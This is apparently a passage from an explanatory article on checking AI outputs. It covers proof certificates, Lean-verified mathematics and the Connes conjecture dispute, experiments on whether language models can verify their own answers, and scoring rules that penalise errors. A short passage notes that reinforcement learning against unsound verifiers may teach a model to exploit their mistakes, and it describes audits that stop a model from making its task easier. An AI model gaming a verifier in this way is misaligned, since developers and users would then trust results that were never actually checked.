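They tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. The model had to output the divisor and the two multipliers that certify it, like 5 and −14 above. They trained it in three ways. In the first, the model imitated answers with valid certificates. The second added reinforcement learning, in which the model generated its own answers and certificates and learned only from those the verifier accepted. In the third, the model imitated certificates that came with some of the steps used to calculate them.

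| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid certificate | Share of right answers the verifier rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Imitating certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Imitating certificates with steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

The false positive rate is always zero, because no wrong answer has a valid certificate. The false negative rate depends on how well the model has learned to write certificates, which is a separate skill from finding the answer. Reinforcement learning took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for imitation. It also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, since otherwise it has nothing to learn from.

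A few lines of ordinary code can compute greatest common divisors and their certificates, so this experiment shows only that a network can learn to supply evidence. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model.

Amit and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from a verifier's decisions has since become a common way to train full-size language models. But many of these verifiers haven't been proven sound, so training may teach a model to exploit their mistakes. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to write programs along with the annotations that an automatic prover needs. To stop a model from making its task easier, the method keeps the specification fixed and audits the submitted code, and a failed audit overrides the automatic prover's approval. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover.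 This could help with tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but a trained verifier doesn't come with a proof of soundness.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematical proofs are the strongest current example of outputs with evidence that can be checked. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, regardless of how the proof was found. According to Scientific American, OpenAI used Lean to certify its model's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds.

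But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended question. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is about positive whole numbers. If the formal statement left out "positive", Lean would accept a one-line disproof, 0³ + 1³ = 1³, even though it doesn't refute Fermat's theorem.

Such mistakes are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 published theorems. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formalized economics and computer science, reports that errors in matching formal statements to papers are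 its most common problem. Sometimes the code assumes something it was supposed to prove.

An announcement can also include claims that the certified statement doesn't cover. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many.

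In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much people still need to read when software checks the proofs. They studied ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI published in August 2026, all with complete Lean proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so someone who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs needs to read only the statements, which are less than 0.3% of the code.

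Reading the statements is harder than their length suggests, because they rely on 218 definitions written specially for them instead of the ones in Lean's main library, which many mathematicians have examined. One result is that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, and its statement includes its own definitions of a computer and of NP. If one of these definitions is subtly wrong, the theorem may be about something other than what was intended. OpenAI's records list the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI reviewed it, though a person may also have read the statements.

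Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over the job of checking that a formal statement matches an informal question, even in principle. A mechanical check would need a formal version of the question, which someone would then have to check against the original question, and so on until a person makes a judgment. This is a good argument that no proof can establish the match. It doesn't show that AI systems are bad at judging it, and the audits of the *Annals* theorems found mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

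### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public dispute. Mathematicians can construct an algebra from any group (a set of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone), and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that this never happens if a group has two properties, known as ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups that all give the same algebra, and Lean accepted its proof that they have both properties.

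A critique appeared within a day, arguing that the groups don't have the ICC property. According to its abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, it traces the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code, and its own two objections also compile in Lean. So both sides had proofs that Lean accepted. Lean can't prove a statement and its opposite unless Lean is faulty, so at least one side's code must have been about something other than the groups in dispute.

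Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They still think reading the statement can't settle the dispute, because the critique is about whether parts of the proof apply to the groups the model constructed. This seems wrong. The theorem is that groups with certain properties exist. If all its definitions are right and the kernel is sound, such groups exist, whether or not anyone has described them correctly in words.

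*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a second counterexample, constructing two different groups that have both properties and give the same algebra. Zhou had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but worked independently of OpenAI's project. Connes's conjecture is therefore false even if the critique is right about OpenAI's groups.

The critique is probably wrong about those too. Commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory, and Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. The only assessment of the Connes result judged the construction sound. However, Sienicki and Sienicki helped produce some of the assessments, and as of September nobody had independently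 reproduced the infinite family.

Their audit also describes a mistake by reviewers who, in an early assessment of another of the ten results, objected to a formula about the probability of failure. Software had dropped a bar over one symbol when it extracted the text from a PDF, which turned the formula into one about the probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the objection, which was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one OpenAI had written.

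### Outputs that no certificate can settle

Only some properties of software can be checked this way. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends that people stop calling programs "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about them. One can prove that a program never crashes, given an accurate model of the machine it runs on, but not that its user interface is good, because there is no formula for a good interface.

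When correctness depends on human judgment, a verifier may need only a few judgments. Suppose a model claims that an expert would approve each of the 1,000 passages in a contract. If a single bad passage ruins the contract, an expert who checks 100 passages at random will miss it 90% of the time. If the contract fails only when at least 50 passages are bad, the same check will find a bad passage in a failing contract more than 99% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives interactive proofs for computations of the second type, in which a small share of wrong judgments can't change the result. It also cites a proof that no such method works for all computations that rely on outside judgments, because some results depend on every judgment.

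Interactive proofs don't help if nobody can say how the judgments combine into a verdict. A verifier can check the sources for an essay's facts and the calculations behind its numbers, but the essay may still be dull or miss the point. A scoring guide would make its quality easier to check, but someone would then have to judge whether the guide measures quality, just as someone has to judge whether a formal statement matches the intended question.

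When a model makes a forecast, the outcome isn't yet available as evidence. If it gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning next year's election, it can supply polls and past results that can be checked, but these don't prove that 60% is right. The election result won't prove it either, since a win is compatible with both 60% and 90%. A long record of forecasts is evidence of how well calibrated the forecaster is, but it doesn't show whether any single forecast was right.

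## Measuring whether a language model can verify what it generates

When an answer comes without a certificate, people often ask a language model whether it is right. Researchers have tested how well models can judge this since at least 2022, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that models recognize correct answers they can't produce, while others found that models can't pick out the best of their own answers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they ran the tests.

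### A test procedure

1. Choose questions with known answers, and use the same questions for generating and verifying. Otherwise, a difference between the two scores may only mean that one set of questions was harder.
2. Have the model answer each question several times, and collect answers from at least one other model. Mark each answer right or wrong, and keep the two models' answers separate.
3. Fix the wording of the verdict prompt, and decide whether the model may reason before giving its verdict. Try out alternatives only on questions that won't be in the test. Show each answer in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it.
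4. Report the false positive and false negative rates for each model's answers. Also report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The score it needs can be the model's probability of "yes" or the share of repeated verdicts that accept the answer.
5. Split the results by difficulty, for example by how often a group of models solves each question.
6. Compare the results with those of a verifier that accepts everything.

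The last step matters most when the generator is good. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. Here is how accepting everything compares with a verifier that has false positive and false negative rates of 10%:

| | Accepts everything | 10% error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 95% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
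| Accepted answers that are wrong | 5% | 0.6% |

A useless verifier can give a higher share of correct verdicts than a useful one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, ranks the useful verifier higher.

A good generator also makes the false positive rate hard to measure, because there are only 50 errors to test on. If the verifier accepts five of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Adding harder questions produces more errors, but one then has to recalculate the share of accepted answers that are wrong, using the error rate expected in actual use.

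### Early experiments

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how common such contradictions are. They asked models for a correct answer half of the time and an incorrect one the other half, then checked whether the model's verdict on each answer matched the request. This kept a model that approves everything from getting a perfect score. For some tasks, they instead had the model choose between two texts in random order.

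GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored lowest, at 52%, on a task where it had to stay true to a persona's beliefs despite a conflicting instruction, and highest, at 95%, on trivia questions.

However, a model can be marked inconsistent even when it verifies correctly. Suppose it has to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to make the total 52. If it writes 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61, and then rejects this answer, the correct rejection counts as an inconsistency. If a generator succeeds on 70% of requests for a right answer and on all requests for a wrong one, and the two kinds of request are equally common, a perfect verifier would score 85%. GPT-4's 76% therefore doesn't show how much of the inconsistency came from its answers and how much from its verdicts.

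*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2024) compared models with people on generating responses, which human judges marked as acceptable or not, and on a matching task of picking the reference response from several candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at generating but worse at picking. When the wrong candidates were only subtly wrong, GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a news article fell from 100% to 19%, while people's accuracy stayed high.

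This supports the claim that skill at generating is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. It doesn't show that the models were worse at verifying than at generating, because the two scores aren't on the same scale. Many different generated summaries can be acceptable, but only one candidate is counted as correct when the model has to choose. The wrong candidates also weren't errors the models had made themselves.

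*Self-[In]Correct* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison. A model answered each question several times and then selected one answer as the best. Jiang and colleagues compared that answer with one picked at random from the same set, scoring both the same way. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's choice wasn't significantly better than the random one. One of the two exceptions was LLaMA-2-70B on trivia, where choosing raised accuracy from 53% to 56%.

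But a test like this can fail to detect a moderately good verifier. Suppose all the candidates are right on 500 of 1,000 questions, all are wrong on 300, and half are right on the other 200. A random pick is right 60% of the time. A model that picks a right answer on 70% of the mixed questions would be right on only 64% of all questions, since its choice makes no difference on the other 800. Failing to find a significant improvement is thus weaker evidence that a model can't verify than it sounds, though the result shows that the benefit was small for those models.

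### Difficulty, generator strength and solving ability

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used a design close to the procedure above. They took about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning from 12 benchmarks, and had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer each one 64 times. Every model then judged a sample of every model's answers, reasoning before it gave a verdict. The samples contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

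Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but their false positive rate showed no clear trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, so they reject a correct answer that doesn't match it.

The generator's strength mainly affected false positives, meaning how often verifiers accepted wrong answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger generators get the easy problems right, which could make their errors harder to catch simply because the remaining problems are harder, so Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error. In the examples they examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, while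 strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts all its right answers. If the verifier has a false positive rate of 32%, the share of wrong answers falls from 20% of those generated to about 7% of those accepted. With a rate of 83%, it falls only to about 17%. Anyone who tests a verifier on a weak model's mistakes and then uses it on a strong model's answers could badly overestimate how much the verifier helps.

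Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers too, but the relationship depended on the problems' difficulty. On problems solved in 40–50% of attempts, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving ability. On mathematics problems solved in only 10–30% of attempts, it levelled off at about 65%, even for the best solvers. On easy problems, strong models with similar solving ability differed widely in how well they verified answers, so solving ability alone isn't enough to choose a verifier.

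### A model's own answers and other models' answers

A better solver may face errors that are harder to detect when it checks its own answers, because those answers come from a stronger generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 37 models and nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The verifier with 10% error rates in the earlier table has a gain of 99.4% − 95%, or 4.4 percentage points. A verifier that accepts every answer has a gain of zero.

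Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers accepted more of their own errors than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer of other families' errors. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-checking, perhaps because they had already checked their answers while solving the problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

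The advantage of checking other families may come partly from how strong the generators are. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five points from checking its own answers, but up to 50 from checking those of a model that is right half the time. Most of the models that a top model checks in other families are weaker than it is, and weaker models make errors that are easier to catch. To isolate the effect of checking one's own work, one would compare how well a model catches its own errors with how well it catches those of an unrelated, equally strong model on the same questions.

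### Recognizing facts before recalling them

Models can also be better at verifying answers than at generating them. Davidson and colleagues traced how this happens by training eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They showed the models each fact in ten different wordings but never a question about it. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to state the answer, to confirm the correct answer and to reject an incorrect one.

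All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a period, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was near zero. In most models, the difference then shrank as both became accurate, though it never fully disappeared in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when the difference appeared or disappeared.

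Forgetting followed a similar pattern. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to generate the invented ones, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

A model can verify well with much less information than it needs to generate. In the birthday example, someone who knows only that the birthday is in autumn and guesses at random among about 91 dates will name the right one about 1% of the time. If they verify with the seasonal rule, which accepts any autumn date, they will always accept the true date and reject about three quarters of random wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. So verification can develop before generation even if both use the same knowledge.

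Davidson and colleagues found the same order when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on real stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor verify facts about events that get little coverage, such as old lottery draws. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify the facts but not reliably generate them, and with a lot of coverage they could do both.

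For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT-5.4 would accept only the right claim 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.12), assuming it judges each claim separately and its mistakes on the two are independent. The rest of the time, it would accept both or neither.

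The altered answers in these tests weren't the models' own errors. Some wrong answers were also harder to reject than others. In a test on American pop charts, both companies' models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that held the given position a week earlier or later. More reasoning didn't noticeably improve verification overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong claims.

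### Comparing verdicts with probabilities

Asking a model to judge its own answer takes an extra run, so it is only worthwhile if the verdict adds information to the probabilities the model has already calculated. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared such verdicts with those probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The model picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod then asked it to judge that answer in one word and used its probability of "True" as the score.

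Phalod compared this with two scores based on the probabilities of the options. One is the average log-probability per token, and the other is the sum, which favours short options. The table gives the AUROC of each score on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: verdict | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: verdict |
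| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Verdicts clearly beat both probability scores for three of the five models on the science questions, but never beat the better of the two scores on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.36 means that it usually gave its wrong answers a higher probability of "True" than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably both choose it and judge it true. This would explain the difference between the two datasets, but Phalod says the experiment doesn't prove it.

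The comparison has some weaknesses. The summed score sometimes picks a different option from the average, and Phalod evaluated it on its own picks, so the summed score and the verdicts weren't ranking the same set of answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was right on only 28% of the science questions, when guessing among four options would get 25%. It is a reasoning model, but it chose and judged answers without reasoning first. The wording of the verdict prompt also mattered. Describing the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

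Probabilities can also be a poor measure because they depend on how common an answer is. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model is much more likely to say "helium" than "oganesson", though both are right. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction from a hypothetical agent that is unsure which answers are valid but never gives one it believes to be wrong.

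Let v be the probability that this agent considers an answer valid. Its probability of giving that answer when asked for a right one is v times a, where a is how often it says the answer when it believes it is valid. Its probability of giving the answer when asked for a wrong one is (1 − v) times b, where b is how often it offers the answer as a wrong one when it believes it is invalid. Dividing one by the other gives

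> (probability as a right answer) / (probability as a wrong answer) = v/(1 − v) × a/b

If a and b both mostly reflect how common the answer is, they roughly cancel, and the ratio depends only on v. Here is an example in which a and b are equal:

| | Oganesson | Oxygen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed valid (v) | 90% | 5% |
| How often the agent says it (a and b) | 0.1% | 20% |
| Probability as a right answer | 0.09% | 1% |
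| Probability as a wrong answer | 0.01% | 19% |
| Ratio | 9 | 0.05 |

Oxygen has a higher uncorrected probability than oganesson, but oganesson has a much higher ratio. Nobody can measure a and b in a real model, so we can only assume that they cancel.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested this ratio and a simpler one, which divides by the probability of the same text without the question. Without any retraining, the AUROC of the model's probabilities changed as follows:

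| Score | Following detailed instructions | Python functions | Naming members of a category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected probability | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Divided by probability as a wrong answer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Divided by probability without the question | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

They write that both corrections also brought the probabilities closer to the model's verdicts on every task, but their own figures show one exception. On Python functions, dividing by the text's probability without the question lowered the correlation with the verdicts from 0.34 to 0.22. The correlation rose in the other five cases, so some of the apparent conflict between what models generate and what they approve arises because the probabilities depend on how common a text is, while the verdicts mostly don't.

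These results can't show whether models are usually better at verifying than at generating, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks where the models' verdicts were already fairly good. Most of the candidate answers also came from sources other than the model judging them, and some had been deliberately spoiled by another model.

### Ranking answers that the model can't produce

The widest gap between generating and verifying comes from an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every node once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up whether each step follows an edge, but finding a correct one is NP-hard. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. The trained model ranked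 the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but it generated no correct routes, even for the graphs it had trained on.

The score was the logarithm of how much training had multiplied a route's probability. If a graph has 12 nodes and exactly one Hamiltonian cycle, there are about 479 million ways to order the nodes, and 24 of them describe the cycle, since it can start at any node and run in either direction. An untrained model that gives every ordering the same probability finds the cycle once in 20 million attempts. If training then doubles the probability of each correct ordering and slightly lowers all the others, the score ranks every correct ordering above every incorrect one, but the model still finds the cycle only once in 10 million attempts. Razin and colleagues proved that, in general, a model can become a perfect verifier in this sense even if its chance of generating a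 correct answer grows by only a constant factor.

This result doesn't show that a model gives good verdicts when asked. Pythia-1B learned from labelled pairs and only had to pick the better of two routes, so guessing would have been right half the time. Calculating the score also requires the probabilities from before training.

### Frontier models as graders of proofs and code

Written proofs are a harder test because a grader has to follow an argument, not just compare final answers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models with existing grades from human experts on AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably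 understate what the best graders can do now. But if only 30% of the proofs are correct and a grader has false positive and false negative rates of 12%, about 24% of the proofs it accepts will be incorrect.

Prompt wording sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. Telling GPT-5.2 to check each step strictly lowered its balanced accuracy by about 27 points, because it then rejected many correct proofs. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13 percentage points more often than the frontier models. (Naik and colleagues call this a false negative, because they treat finding a flaw as the positive result.) Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it.

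These failures were partly due to the prompts. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for better ones, and found a set of 12 with which GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors. One of these prompts is an instruction to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Used alone, such prompts reject too many correct proofs. The final version made 12 calls with a mix of prompts and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

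In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check one step at a time. When a proof contained an invalid step, they asked the same model separately whether that step's conclusion followed from its premises. Models often rejected the invalid steps they had written. This is clear evidence that a model can catch some of its own mistakes, and it suggests that checking a long answer one step at a time may help.

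Results for code are more mixed. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged, without running the code, whether programs met a written description. They often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for explanations and corrections. They accepted faulty programs less often, though some models did so frequently on a set of short programs with bugs.

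A model can also write tests for a program instead of giving a verdict, but this is a different skill. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two on the same programming tasks. Models that judged programs well had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 (F1 combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that are accepted). The tests these models wrote caught 94–99.8% of faulty programs, but only 19–42% of correct programs passed them.

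Most of the false rejections came from test suites that also rejected the reference solution. Among suites that accepted it, the false rejection rate on other correct programs was at most 5%. A single wrong expected output makes a suite reject every correct program, which may have happened in many cases. Anyone with even one program known to be correct can use it to discard most of the bad suites.

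### Why the results disagree

Davidson and colleagues found that models were better at verifying answers than at generating them, while Jiang and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. A single model could produce both results. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. On each of the other 40, it always gives the same wrong answer, and it accepts only that answer when asked to judge answers to the question.

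| Test | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Answer each question | 60% |
| Judge the right answer and a random wrong answer to each question | 80% |
| Judge its own answers | 60% |
| Choose the best of five of its own answers | 60% |

The model's accuracy appears 20 points higher at verification than at generation when the wrong answers are random, because the model rejects them even on questions it gets wrong. Verification also has a higher baseline, since guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost none of the answers. When the model judges its own answers, it approves every error, so it is no more accurate at verification than at generation.

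This doesn't explain all of the advantage that Davidson and colleagues found. The model in the example accepts the right answer exactly as often as it generates it, but GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of the correct basketball scores and generated only 50% of them. It accepted just 12% of the altered scores, so it recognized some scores that it couldn't reliably produce.

Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers are better verifiers, which also seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that better solvers gain no more than weaker ones from checking their own answers. Zhou and colleagues had every verifier judge answers from the same 15 models, so stronger and weaker verifiers faced the same errors. When models check their own answers, a better solver has fewer errors to catch and they are subtler, which can cancel out its greater skill.

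It is less clear whether models are lenient towards their own work. Lu and colleagues concluded that models are biased towards solutions like their own, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested for leniency towards a model's own proofs and found no compelling evidence of it. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues mostly gave the verifier a problem and a final answer, so it had to solve the problem again and could repeat its original mistake. A formal proof lays out every step, so the verifier can check each one without finding the proof again.

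## Deciding what to accept

Someone who has measured a verifier's error rates still has to decide how strict to be. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but an overestimate of how many people a lift can carry may injure someone.

### The cost rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being correct, it earns on average

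> p − (1 − p)·L

This is positive when p·(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above the confidence threshold

> t = L/(1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of two thirds.) The same rule applies to accepting someone else's answer, where p is the probability that the answer is correct given everything the person deciding knows, including a verifier's verdict.

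A scoring system can also give credit for declining instead of deducting points for errors. A correct answer then earns 1, "I don't know" earns t, and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the two systems reward the same behaviour. Giving credit may be easier to explain, because if "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, it clearly makes sense to answer only when one is more than 75% sure.

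When L is zero, as in most benchmarks, the threshold is zero and any guess is better than none. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know", and the credit is small. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up selecting for guessing.

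Two OpenAI models show this effect when tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 20.6% of them and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns 1 point, any penalty above about 0.08 points per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini averages −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05, so a program that always replies "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it declined some questions it could have answered correctly. When told that errors carried no penalty, it answered almost every question and was right on 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

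### Telling the model what an error costs

A penalty that appears only in the scoring can't affect how a model answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring system in the prompt. They tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models of the time, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, an agreement check with only one repeat. The model answers the question twice and judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

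The first table shows the average scores when the prompt contained only the question. The answers are the same at every penalty, so the error rate is the difference between the scores at L = 0 and L = 1. The last two columns are calculated from this difference and are approximate.

| Model | Consistency test | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
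| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Always abstaining scores zero. At a penalty of 3, that beats all four models when they don't use the consistency test, and at a penalty of 9 it beats them even when they do. The test lowers plain accuracy for every model, so a developer judged on accuracy has a reason not to use it.

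Here are the scores when the prompt stated the penalty:

| Model | L = 0, no test | L = 0, with test | L = 1, no test | L = 1, with test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the test, stating a penalty of 1 raised the models' scores by 3 to 20 percentage points. At penalties of 3 and 9, though, all four models still scored below zero without the test. A model that answers only when it really has at least a 90% chance of being right can't have a negative average score at a penalty of 9. These models must have overestimated their chances or failed to follow the rule.

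When the prompt stated the penalty, the test improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt such methods. But the improvement at zero is partly due to a change in the method. Abstaining had no benefit there, so the model used its second look to choose the better of its two answers. At a penalty of 1, the test also improved every model's score when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. So most of the incentive to use the test seems to come from having a penalty at all. Stating the penalty adds another 2 to 5 points to the scores with the test.

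Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. And the three-way grading has no category for a useful reply such as "I'd guess March, but I'm not sure".

### How many accepted outputs are correct

The cost rule needs the probability that an accepted output is correct. Let a be the generator's accuracy, TPR the share of valid outputs that the verifier accepts, and FPR its false positive rate. A fraction a·TPR of all outputs are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)·FPR are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

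> a·TPR / (a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR)

If a = 0.05, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, this is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%.

It's often easier to work with odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct are the odds before the check multiplied by TPR/FPR. A threshold of t = L/(1 + L) corresponds to odds of L to 1, so accepting the verifier's selections is worthwhile on average when

> a/(1 − a) × TPR/FPR > L

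The table gives the smallest TPR/FPR that meets this condition:

| Generator's accuracy | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
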